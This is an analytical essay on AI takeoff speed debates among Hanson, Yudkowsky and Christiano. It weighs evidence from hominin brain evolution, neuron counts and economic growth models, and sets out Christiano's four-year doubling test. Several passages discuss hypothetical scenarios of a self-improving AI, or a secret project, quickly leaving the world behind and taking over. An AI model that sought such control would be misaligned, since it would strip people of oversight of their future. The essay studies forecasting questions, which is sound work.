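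Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had written that the largest changes happen when something alters the process that produces improvements, as brains with culture did when they began to outpace natural selection. Hanson inferred that the rise of humans should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did, but his figures showed accelerations of similar size for all three. This would be a serious objection if the figures were reliable, but it depends on the figure for the rise of humans, which is the least reliable in the series.

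Yudkowsky denied that growth in population or output measures how well evolution or people find better designs. A new kind of wolf that needs 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting may replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will then be fewer wolves. Better weapons can likewise spread through human societies without supporting more people. He called Hanson's growth modes a "pure phenomenology", a description of what happened that leaves out the causes.

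The wolf example shows that population can be a poor measure of ability, but it also makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test. Hanson could not see how Yudkowsky could be confident in abstractions he could not check against history or other data. He also asked why a future change in the process of improvement should cause a speed-up if past changes had not reliably done so. Yudkowsky said he needed much less precision than Hanson, because he was only asking whether AI's returns on self-improvement would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. But he still needed evidence that the range is narrow, and the rise of humans provides little if nobody knows how to measure that rise.

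Yudkowsky was right that economic history can't show that AI belongs in the same class as farming, and Hanson was right that no test had favored Yudkowsky's causal account over his own. The argument about faster engineers is the strongest either man made about causes, but it supports a great acceleration, which Hanson also expected.

### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that whoever moved first in an intelligence explosion would soon control a far greater share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The motion did not mention the rise of humans, the one case in Hanson's series where the first movers took nearly everything.

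In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson won in the sense that he gained ground on Yudkowsky, but he thought this probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates. Both sides lost votes, and the total fell from 85 to 65. A commenter who had heard the recording said that more people were undecided at the end. The result is better evidence of how unsettling the arguments were than of which was better.

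In discussing brains, Hanson concentrated on architecture, the general design of a mind as opposed to what it knows. He concluded that one AI team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. An audience member asked about his view that social skills separated humans from chimpanzees, and whether a computer might acquire those skills and persuade other computers to revolt. Yudkowsky emphasised speed. According to one commenter, he compared eight hours of thinking by a human-like mind on a laptop to 2,500 years of thinking by a human brain.

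Another commenter used the human case to attack Hanson's argument about leaks. In this scenario, AI improves gradually and publicly until many groups have systems about as capable as a chimpanzee. If human-level AI is then only a small step away, one group could take that step in secret and run the resulting systems cheaply on a large scale. Leaks before that step would not prevent a local takeoff. The scenario requires the small-change claim to hold for AI as well as for apes, and the secret to last. A different commenter noted that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, a delay that would be very long in an economy of machine minds.

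### Hanson's later position

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson has since said that he might change his mind if he saw examples of large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would particularly influence him. Part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore a question for neuroscience. Finding a crucial new mechanism in human brains would support the idea that minds can improve in large steps, while Hanson's expectation of many small innovations looks better if human brains are mostly enlarged primate brains with many modest adjustments.

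Hanson returned to the subject publicly in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. His own list of appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes several conversations about AI risk that April and May, among them a podcast episode called *Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong*.

Hanson still treats the rise of humans as one case in a series. In Info-Tech's interview *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, he says that foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrialists replaced farmers. He expects new forms to keep winning in the long run, and advises people in the old form to join the new world as best they can. Many foragers could take up farming, and many farmers' children found work in factories. But other primates could not become human foragers, so his advice is useful only if people are more able to join the next transition than chimpanzees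 were to join that one.

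## What can growing hominin brains tell us about returns to intelligence?

In 2008 Hanson complained that nobody could check Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds against historical data. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the fossil record as a partial check. He thought the growth of hominin brains ruled out some views about how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment could be.

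He described three possible futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain is so much harder than the last that self-improvement soon stalls. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, AIs gradually speed up economic growth but no single AI contributes much of the total. In an intelligence explosion, one AI gains so much from each round of improvement that it quickly leaves the rest of the world behind.

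One argument for a fizzle is that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in performance. Yudkowsky replied that hominins cannot have faced such a barrier. Their brains grew only about fourfold from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo sapiens*, so a hundredfold increase was evidently unnecessary. But a fourfold increase is two doublings, so the reply works only if the mental gap between *Australopithecus* and us is much greater than two of the gains that supposedly require a doubling each.

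### Why a more efficient brain might shrink

The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide energy among the organs until the last unit each one uses adds about the same amount to fitness (the number of surviving descendants). If an extra unit did more good in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems.

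Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If the animal already outwits its prey as well as it needs to, selection will favor keeping the energy saving, and the brain will shrink. Yudkowsky compared this to buying more efficient bulbs for a room that is already bright enough, which lowers the electricity bill. But cheaper lighting can lead people to light so many more rooms that they spend more on it in total, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

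Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of hominin brains that something like the Jevons paradox had occurred, with better algorithms (ways of organising thought) making extra brain tissue more valuable than before. When he announced the paper in *New report*, he presented this as an idea his readers would not have heard, but warned that brain growth is "not... direct evidence about an intelligence scaling factor from brain size". Selection enlarges brains only if extra neurons improve thinking and better thinking produces more descendants, so brain growth reflects both effects together.

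### An illustration with numbers

A simple model, which is not Yudkowsky's, illustrates what follows from this argument but is not meant as an estimate. Let *N* be the number of neurons and *a* the efficiency of the brain's algorithms. Cognitive ability is *aN*^α, and the brain's benefit to fitness is that ability raised to the power β, or (*aN*^α)^β. Each neuron also reduces fitness by a fixed amount *p*. Values of α and β below 1 mean diminishing returns.

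Selection enlarges the brain until one more neuron adds exactly as much fitness as it costs:

αβ · *a*^β · *N*^(αβ−1) = *p*

Solving for *N* gives an optimal brain size proportional to *a*^(β/(1−αβ)). If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is two-thirds, and an eightfold gain in efficiency makes the optimal brain four times as large. Cognitive ability then rises 16-fold, because the better algorithms multiply it by eight and the extra neurons multiply it by two.

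The result changes if fitness rises more slowly with cognitive ability. If fitness rises only with the logarithm of ability, the best *N* is α/*p*, and better algorithms don't change it. If fitness levels off faster still, for example as 1 − 1/ability, the same eightfold gain in efficiency shrinks the brain to a quarter of its size.

Better algorithms therefore could not have enlarged hominin brains if returns had diminished this sharply. But brains could still grow under milder diminishing returns, which occur at both steps of the fourfold example. Growth is also very weak evidence about α, the return on adding neurons to a brain whose algorithms stay the same. With α at 0.1, quadrupling the neurons raises ability by only 15%, yet selection would still quadruple them if the algorithms became about 14 times as efficient. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the fourfold increase shows very little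 about the size of the return on larger brains with constant algorithms.

### Cheaper food

Brains could also have grown because the cost per neuron fell. In the same model, with α and β at 0.5 and no change in algorithms, a fall to about 35% of the original cost quadruples *N* but only doubles cognitive ability. An observer who measured only skulls could not tell this history from the one in which ability rose 16-fold. A lower cost per neuron would enlarge the brain even if fitness rose only with the logarithm of ability, a case that Yudkowsky's argument was supposed to exclude.

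The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking made it easy enough to get the energy a human brain needs. Muehlhauser interviewed her about this work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014). *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* likewise suggests that a shortage of energy may keep other apes from evolving more neurons, and that human ancestors possibly overcame this limit. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain uses about as much energy as expected for a primate brain with that many neurons, which fits the model's assumption that each neuron uses a constant amount of energy.

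Cooking probably came too late to explain the whole increase in brain size. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire use are about a million years old, and hominin brains had begun to grow roughly a million years before that. Eating more meat or pounding food with stones could have made larger brains easier to fuel before then. But the extra energy could have fueled any organ, and hominins used an unusually large share of it for their brains, so larger brains must have been an advantage.

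Better thinking and easier access to food may also have caused each other, since a cleverer hominin finds more to eat. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes human brain growth as the product of several cycles, including a metabolic one, that reinforced each other. Better algorithms may therefore be part of the reason neurons became easier to support. The growth of the brain is good evidence that extra cognition kept giving hominins a net benefit, but much weaker evidence that their algorithms improved greatly.

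### Better algorithms or more neurons?

Yudkowsky thought that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic". His main reason for emphasizing algorithms over brain size was how long human evolution took. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if an *Australopithecus* brain only had to become four times as large, he would have expected the change to take much less time than it did.

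That reasoning fails if something else limited brain size. If hominins could support more neurons only as their food improved, their brains would have grown slowly even if size alone accounted for the gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky did consider another limit, the difficulty of delivering babies with large heads. He doubted that humans were right at that limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

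He also looked at differences among living people. Brain size correlates at about 0.3 with IQ, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation, and some of that may be due to childhood nutrition or disease. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than an average scientist, but his head was not twice as large. These comparisons suggest that brain size has a minor influence on intelligence within one species, but they are weaker evidence about a size difference as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

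Neuroscientists can compare the species more directly by counting neurons. Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stains them and counts a sample under a microscope. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that a human brain contains as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and called it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. About 19% of its neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, a proportion similar to that in other mammals.

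Adding neurons enlarges a primate brain unusually little. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. Differences like this help explain why a capuchin monkey, with a 52-gram brain, behaves more flexibly than a capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain.

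Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, but the same layers and the same proportions of cell types. Evolution seems to have added more modules of an existing kind.

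Neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain has no proper justification, and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. The spread in these averages is about as wide as the reported gap between humans and other great apes, although comparing species by the same method should cancel some of the error.

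It is also unclear how much the number of neurons matters. Herculano-Houzel predicted that elephants would have fewer neurons than humans, despite their larger brains. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) instead reported that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cortex is twice as large as ours but has a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that the number of cortical neurons was therefore the likely limit on cognitive ability. This is plausible, but she proposed it after her prediction about the whole brain had failed, so elephants cannot also count as a successful test of it.

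Other evidence is mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* notes that experiments on guppies bred for larger brains support a link between neurons and cognitive performance, but a study of laboratory mice found none. It concludes that even in primates, the best-studied group, the evidence that neuron counts make an outstanding contribution remains ambiguous.

If size does not explain the human advantage, some other change in part of the brain might. The usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning. Old measurements quoted in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* put it at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But a later study by Mariana Gabi and colleagues, covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), found no relative increase in prefrontal neurons during human evolution.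 *A Brain for Speech* calls the question contentious and suggests that the prefrontal cortex grew along with other regions that combine information from several senses.

Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about a study in which only about a quarter of the variation in primate brain structure was associated with overall brain size. She saw no conflict with her own results, because one region can grow relative to another while each keeps the normal primate ratio of neurons to mass. Similarly, two brains could have equal numbers of neurons in every region and still connect them differently. She said it was still an open question how the number of synapses in humans compares with the number in other species.

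Neuron counts therefore can't refute the claim that better algorithms mattered more than brain size, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with any number of neural tweaks. But the counts do make his "almost certainly" too strong, because size alone could explain more of the difference than he allowed, and nobody has yet identified the better algorithms.

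Rejecting his claim would not make a sudden takeoff less likely. If doubling or tripling an ape's neurons was enough to make a human, the return on extra hardware was enormous, and an AI might gain as much by renting more computers. A stronger argument against sudden takeoff is that accumulated knowledge, rather than the individual brain, explains most of the gap between apes and humans. Yudkowsky discussed that possibility separately.

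### Did later improvements take longer?

The steady-returns claim rests on Yudkowsky's 2008 observation that later steps in brain evolution had not taken much longer than earlier ones. In 2013 Yudkowsky allowed about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. (Today's dates would shorten the earlier interval to a little over two million years, which doesn't affect his point.)

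He admitted that the intervals prove nothing without some measure of how much hominins improved in each. He pointed to tools, campfires, throats suited to speech, and a chart of brain size over time, and judged that they all looked "linear—or moderately superlinear", meaning that progress was steady or sped up somewhat. He called this hand-waving. Of these measures, only brain volume is easy to track over millions of years, and it is a poor measure of ability for the reasons above.

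He also argued that if returns had diminished strongly, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. For example, if full grammar was far harder to evolve than protolanguage (words without grammar), chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage while hominins were still evolving grammar. But one species dominates in intelligence, whereas no single species dominates among the millions that are poisonous.

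The absence of a rival to humans today is weak evidence about whether returns to intelligence were rising or falling. Chimpanzees would catch up only if selection were pushing them in the same direction, and perhaps in their forests it wasn't. Modern humans also once had near competitors. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, Neanderthals, like modern humans, had some of the largest brains for their body size, but had evolved them by a different route. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago. When two species compete for the same land and food, a small lead may be enough for one to replace the other.

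Luck might distort the record too, since only a species that became intelligent can study how it happened. Yudkowsky drew on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which he explained by imagining lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. If each lock normally takes much longer than five hours, the few people who open them all will tend to have spent similar times on each, even if one lock was ten times harder than another. Extremely improbable steps in the history of life should likewise be spread across billions of years, so one is unlikely to have fallen within the few million years from apes to humans. This is a good reason to think that our ancestors did not need astronomical luck at the end, but they could still have faced ordinary diminishing returns.

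### Stronger selection on brains

A more serious objection is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger. If it acted a thousand times more strongly on brains after *Homo erectus* appeared, the last 1.8 million years might contain as much selection for intelligence as all earlier animal history. The late improvements would then have required a great deal of selection, even though they came quickly.

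Yudkowsky thought that selection on hominin brains had almost certainly intensified, because having the better brain matters more in a contest between two humans than in one between two scorpions. He had also been shocked by a 2007 claim that human genes had been changing up to a hundred times faster since the start of farming, though he thought much of that change involved things like digesting milk and wheat.

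He answered that evolution can select for many mutations at once, but only if they don't depend on each other. If mutation B is useful only to animals that already have mutation A, then A has to become common before selection can favour B. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *n*. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*n*)/*s* generations. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance of spreading, and needs 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to spread through a population of 500,000.

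Humans and chimpanzees separated a quarter of a million generations ago, which is enough time for fewer than 300 such mutations if each had to finish spreading before the next began. Yudkowsky used this limit to explain why the human brain still looks so much like a chimpanzee's after so much selection. He argued that strong selection could adjust many independent details, but there was no time for it to build a complicated new organ.

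He also thought the formulas set a lower limit on returns to intelligence. A mutation with a 0.3% advantage has only a 0.6% chance of spreading through the population, and needs 8,750 generations to do it. If returns had fallen very far, the brain would have stopped evolving.

But the floor applies to fitness, not to cognitive ability, which is what matters for AI. If hominins preferred the wittiest available mate, someone who was only slightly wittier could have had many more children. Yudkowsky granted that sexual selection might have inflated the rewards in this way, and that an AI working on protein folding would not be disproportionately rewarded for being slightly better. Competition to outwit other people could have had the same effect. Cognitive improvements might have become steadily smaller while the reward for each stayed high. One reader of Yudkowsky's *New report* noted that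 in mathematical models of search, improvements do become harder to find over time.

Yudkowsky could reply that if there was much more selection, the human mind must be much further from the chimpanzee mind than the dates suggest, and that returns per unit of selection were merely steady. That reply keeps the claim that returns were steady but gives up the claim that the change was small, because hominin brains would have gone through as much selection in two million years as other brains do in hundreds of millions. Human evolution would have to show a large gain from a little selection to suggest that AI developers might stumble on something similar.

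### From selection to self-improvement

Yudkowsky then returned to his 2008 contrast between a mind improved from outside and one that improves itself. He asked what would happen if a self-improving mind faced the same difficulties that natural selection had, and called this *folding in the curve*.

His idea can be written as an equation, though he did not work it out in this form. Let *P* be all the effort that has gone into improving a mind so far, and let the mind's ability be *P*^γ. Under steady natural selection, *P* increases at a constant rate, so ability grows as time to the power γ. A straight line on the chart means that γ is 1, and moderately superlinear growth means it is a little more than 1. If ability now determines how fast effort accumulates, then

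d*P*/d*t* = *P*^γ

If *P* starts at 1 and γ is not 1, the solution is *P* = (1 + (1−γ)*t*)^(1/(1−γ)). If γ is below 1, growth is polynomial and continues forever, but at a falling percentage rate. If γ is 1, growth is exponential. If γ is above 1, *P* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(γ−1), although in practice a shortage of energy or materials would end the growth before then.

| γ | Effort accumulated after 10 units of time | Ability after 10 units of time |
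| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.9 | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| 1 | about 22,000 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite | infinite |

If "linear or moderately superlinear" is the right description, a self-improving mind grows at least exponentially. But the fossil and archaeological evidence is too sparse to distinguish a γ of 0.9 from one of 1.1. Intensifying selection also lowers the estimate. Suppose ability grew as time to the power 1.2, while accumulated selection grew as time to the power 1.5. The chart would curve upwards, yet γ would be 1.2 divided by 1.5, or 0.8. Yudkowsky recognised that returns on selection were probably lower than returns on time, and said that strictly linear returns could easily explain the chart, but he thought the evidence left little room for returns below linear.

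The equation also doesn't support his prediction that a self-improving mind will either get stuck or take off explosively. For every γ between 0 and 1, the whole range of diminishing returns, the mind keeps improving without taking off explosively.

γ doesn't determine the speed either. A unit of time in the table is the time the mind would need, at its starting ability, to match all the effort that has gone into it so far. If that is a century, exponential growth doubles the mind's ability every 69 years, and if it is a week, about every five days. Fossils can't show which is closer to the truth, so Yudkowsky needed other reasons to expect a fast takeoff, such as the speed of computers and the inefficiency of evolution.

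He also had to assume that the curve continues above the human level. He argued that nobody has found a reason why it should bend there, and that human minds leave plenty of room for improvement. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This makes it unlikely that humans are near the limit of what a mind can do, but it doesn't show that the next improvements would be as easy as the last ones.

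### Evolution's difficulties and the engineers'

All of this concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve a brain. Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find the same improvements easier because they can plan ahead. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, since half a wheel is no use to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards. He compared evolution to a car industry in which every 2% improvement to an engine had a 4% chance of adoption and took a thousand generations to spread. He argued that if such a slow and unreliable process could reach human intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard in an absolute sense.

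He used this to argue that the last stretch of AI development would be short. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce *Homo sapiens*. The two species share most of their brain structures, and he described human intelligence as icing on a chimpanzee cake. In his view, engineers who could build the earlier intelligence should not have much trouble adding the rest.

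The comparison holds only if engineers are better than evolution by roughly the same factor throughout. If evolution took 500 million years to do what engineers did in 80, the engineers worked about six million times faster. At that rate, they would match the remaining 1.8 million years of evolution in less than four months. For that last part to take them 90 years instead, their advantage would have to shrink about 300-fold. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen while engineers remained better than evolution at every stage, but he considered it improbable without specific evidence for such an irregularity.

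A 300-fold change is less strange if engineers are not following evolution's path. Computers beat people at chess long before they could do most things a chimpanzee can, and they play it very differently. In a footnote, Yudkowsky said that if the last stretch turned out to take as long as everything before it, he would suppose that developers had matched *Homo erectus* on most problems by methods that did not carry over to what *Homo sapiens* can do. The fossil record would then be a poor guide to how much work was left. The cake-and-icing argument is much stronger for a project that rebuilds an animal brain piece by piece than for one that trains systems to be useful, because such systems may master some human skills early and others very late.

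## Why did Christiano think the jump to humans says little about AI?

In *Takeoff speeds*, which he posted on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018, Christiano argued that natural selection had hardly selected chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans powerful, whereas AI developers will select for useful abilities all along. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky, who, when comparing evolution's progress with that of engineers, assumed that both were working on roughly the same problem. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their exchange on Discord, includes much of the essay along with Yudkowsky's objections.

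Christiano expected that before developers built an incredibly intelligent AI, they would build a slightly worse one that transformed the world almost as much. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, because a chimpanzee's brain looks like a slightly worse human brain, yet chimpanzees have not transformed the world. If AI worked the same way, developers could build the equivalent of a chimpanzee, find little use for it, and be one small step away from a system that could take over.

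### What evolution selected chimpanzees for

A chimpanzee leaves more descendants if it is good at finding fruit, avoiding leopards and getting along with other chimpanzees, but not if it is slightly better at science. Christiano thought the skills chimpanzees need overlap somewhat with those humans are good at, since otherwise evolution would never have produced humans. But he thought the overlap was small enough that simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science or accumulating culture without selection ever favouring those changes.

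He thought that evolution generally produces gradual change in whatever it selects for but can produce very sudden change in everything else, and that the same is true of technology. For example, cars abruptly become quieter in slow traffic when a manufacturer switches to electric motors, although it may have switched mainly to save fuel and cut emissions. Developers will be trying to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve fairly steadily, even if some of its other properties jump.

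Christiano also compared humans and chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do. He thought humans were clearly better even at these, but by a much smaller margin, more like the difference between chimpanzees and gibbons or between lemurs and squirrels. His rule predicts this, but the claim is hard to check because there is no common scale for how well different species cope with life in a forest.

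In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates the argument with a company that designs brilliant products but has never had a sales department. When it opens one, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The company seems to have become vastly more capable, but sales jumped only because its chief executive had neglected an obvious way to make money. AI companies care about making money, so they are unlikely to leave a simple and very profitable improvement unused for long.

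The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave another example in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Someone who has studied physics for years may pick up abstract algebra much faster than a beginner. A chart of their abilities would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. We can infer from the jump what the person had been studying, but very little about whether people learn algebra in jumps.

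What evolution selects for can also change as a species and its surroundings change. A skill that was once nearly useless may become valuable, and selection for it can strengthen quite quickly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* mentions runaway sexual selection and invasive species as other cases where biological change is sudden because the objective has changed. Christiano thought similar shifts do happen as training adjusts a single AI system's network in many small steps. He did not expect them in machine learning as a whole, because researchers would keep looking for useful systems whatever happened inside any one of them.

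The argument therefore has two versions. Evolution either produced human abilities by accident while selecting for something else, or began selecting for them late and then made rapid but continuous progress. The second version fits well with Yudkowsky's claim of steady returns, and it explains why hominin progress looks like a jump on a chart that includes the hundreds of millions of years before selection changed.

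### Doesn't evolution always select for fitness?

An obvious objection is that evolution selects for fitness, and intelligence has greatly increased human fitness. There are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If fitness was always the target, evolution did improve suddenly at what it was selecting for.

Christiano replied that natural selection favors mutations that help the animals carrying them now, regardless of whether their distant descendants might use them to farm or build engines. An AI company, by contrast, can spend years on a system that earns nothing at first if it expects the system to be valuable later.

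He also pointed out that selection acts mostly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Suppose someone in a band of 50 people invents a better fish trap and shows everyone how to make it. If all 50 then raise 10% more children, the band grows, but the inventor's genes are no more common within it than before. Christiano wrote that individuals "barely benefit at all from passing knowledge on to the next generation".

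This argument works better for teaching than for learning. Someone who copies the fish trap eats more fish, so selection should favour good learners even if it does little for good teachers. Still, a good learner gains little in a group where nobody knows much worth copying. The reply makes it plausible that selection for culture was weak for a long time, but it does not show how weak.

### General ability, early and weak

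Christiano also discussed an idea Yudkowsky had raised in 2008, that general intelligence may have a critical threshold. A mind below the threshold would get stuck however long it thought, while one above it could keep learning on its own and eventually reach any level of ability. Christiano called such a mind universal.

Christiano expected AI to cross such a threshold early and without much effect. Developers have to trade generality against other qualities, such as speed. If generality is valuable enough, they will accept a general system that is slow and clumsy, and then improve it. He expected the best available combinations of generality and speed to improve gradually, so the first general AI would perform poorly.

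Christiano even thought that people could already have built a universal AI in 2018, but that it would have been too slow to be worth building. He did not argue for this bold claim in the essay, saying that the argument was too complicated and that his case did not depend on it. His point about trade-offs is more persuasive, but it assumes that developers can add generality a little at a time. If generality requires several parts that are useless separately, there may be no clumsy early version to sell.

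In a podcast interview, Christiano applied the same idea to animals. He found it conceivable that a brain only as smart as a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would easily outcompete humans at those tasks. An AI as sophisticated as a chimpanzee might then do a good part of the useful work humans can do, because its developers would have selected it for that work from the beginning.

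A writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that Yudkowsky and Soares had used very similar observations to explain why they expected a fast takeoff. If a crow-sized brain with the right design could do science, existing computers may already be powerful enough, and whoever finds the design could get an enormous gain at once. Christiano must also assume that there are many partly right designs on the way, each useful enough for developers to notice, and the history of apes isn't enough to show whether that is true.

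### How much can the jump change a forecast?

Christiano summed up his case by saying that the prior probability of his story "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". In other words, the more plausible his explanation would have seemed before anyone knew about the jump to humans, the less we can learn about intelligence from the jump.

Suppose intelligence is either inherently jumpy, so that small improvements in design sometimes bring huge gains in ability, or it isn't. By Bayes' rule, learning about the jump to humans changes the odds as follows:

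new odds of jumpiness = old odds × P(jump if jumpy) / P(jump if not jumpy)

Let *q* be the probability that, if intelligence is not jumpy, evolution would still produce a jump like the one to humans because it was selecting for something else. The probability of the jump is then at least *q* if intelligence is not jumpy, and at most 1 if it is. So the jump can multiply the odds that intelligence is jumpy by at most 1/*q*.

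Take someone who thought there was a 20% chance that intelligence is jumpy, which is odds of 1 to 4. If *q* is 0.3, the jump multiplies these odds by at most 3.33. The new odds are at most 3.33 to 4, which is a probability of about 45%. The limit is very different for other values of *q*:

| *q* | Most the odds can be multiplied by | Highest probability of jumpiness, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
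| 0.05 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 24% |

These are upper limits because, even if intelligence is jumpy, evolution might not have produced a jump in the last few million years. If the chance of one was only 60%, then with *q* at 0.3 the odds would at most double, and the probability would rise to no more than 33%.

Christiano's conclusion that evolution doesn't tell us much therefore requires *q* to be fairly large, but his remark doesn't show that it is. *q* has to include both the chance that evolution was selecting for something else and the chance that this would produce a jump as large as the one we know about. If someone thinks the first is 30% likely but would lead to so large a jump only half the time, *q* is 0.15, and the probability of jumpiness could rise from 20% to about 63%. People are also likely to set *q* too high,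 because Christiano devised the explanation after the jump was already known.

Someone who already finds jumpiness likely can still end up confident in it. With *q* at 0.3, a starting probability of 50% can rise to 77%. The bound is most useful for arguing against people who had no strong opinion about AI until they heard the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

### The four-year test

Christiano wanted a definition of gradual takeoff that later events could prove wrong, so he proposed testing whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He expected that it would, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

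Christiano thought AI would probably raise economic growth to something like 50% a year before raising it to 100%, and that years, rather than months or decades, would separate the two. In a section of the essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", he also argued that people who expect a gradual takeoff should expect AI to make the world strange sooner.

Christiano at first believed that a takeoff that failed his test would be more abrupt than anything in economic history. AI Impacts looked for earlier cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two in one set of estimates, between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the time farming spread. Christiano accepted that he had probably been wrong but suspected that better data would smooth out these accelerations. The estimates for that period are mostly guesses about population,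 so they are weak evidence either way.

More seriously, steady progress in AI can fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before dominating it. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AIs can replace human workers and world output is human output plus AI output.

Suppose AI output triples every year. In the year when it grows from 100% to 300% of human output, the total doubles. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of its level at the start, or about 1% of human output. AI growth alone therefore almost doubled the total in those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling before the one-year doubling starts, so this takeoff just counts as gradual.

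If AI output grew fivefold every year and human output grew 3% a year, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was about a third of human output. Over the previous four years, world output would have grown by only about half. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although AI output grew at a constant rate and nobody made a sudden discovery. Failing the test would therefore not show that AI had gone through anything like the jump from chimpanzees to humans.

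Christiano thought that growth would start earlier in reality than in this model, because people and AIs should produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. Other critics doubted that output was the right measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls world output overrated because people could lose control of the future to AI before growth speeds up at all, and the test would then come too late to be useful.

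Christiano was also less sure of a gradual takeoff than his reputation suggests. Alexander was surprised when Christiano told him he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano said he had given it 30% when he wrote his own essay and had since moved to between 40% and 50%. But he put nearly all of this probability on cases that would only just fail his test. He gave less than 10% to the kind of takeoff in which AI seems to leap straight from minor effects to overwhelming ones, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed much more than one might infer from the one-in-three figure.

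### The essay's reception, 2018–2021

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post, Christiano wrote that he did not feel he really understood the fast-takeoff view, although many people in AI safety held it strongly. Early readers of the essay were mostly sympathetic. One, who had not seen the point about chimpanzees before, found the overall argument reasonably persuasive but wondered whether other people meant the same thing by slow and fast takeoff. Another found it more convincing than Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Christiano replied that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that minds are messy and have many parts, distracted from the strongest part of the case.

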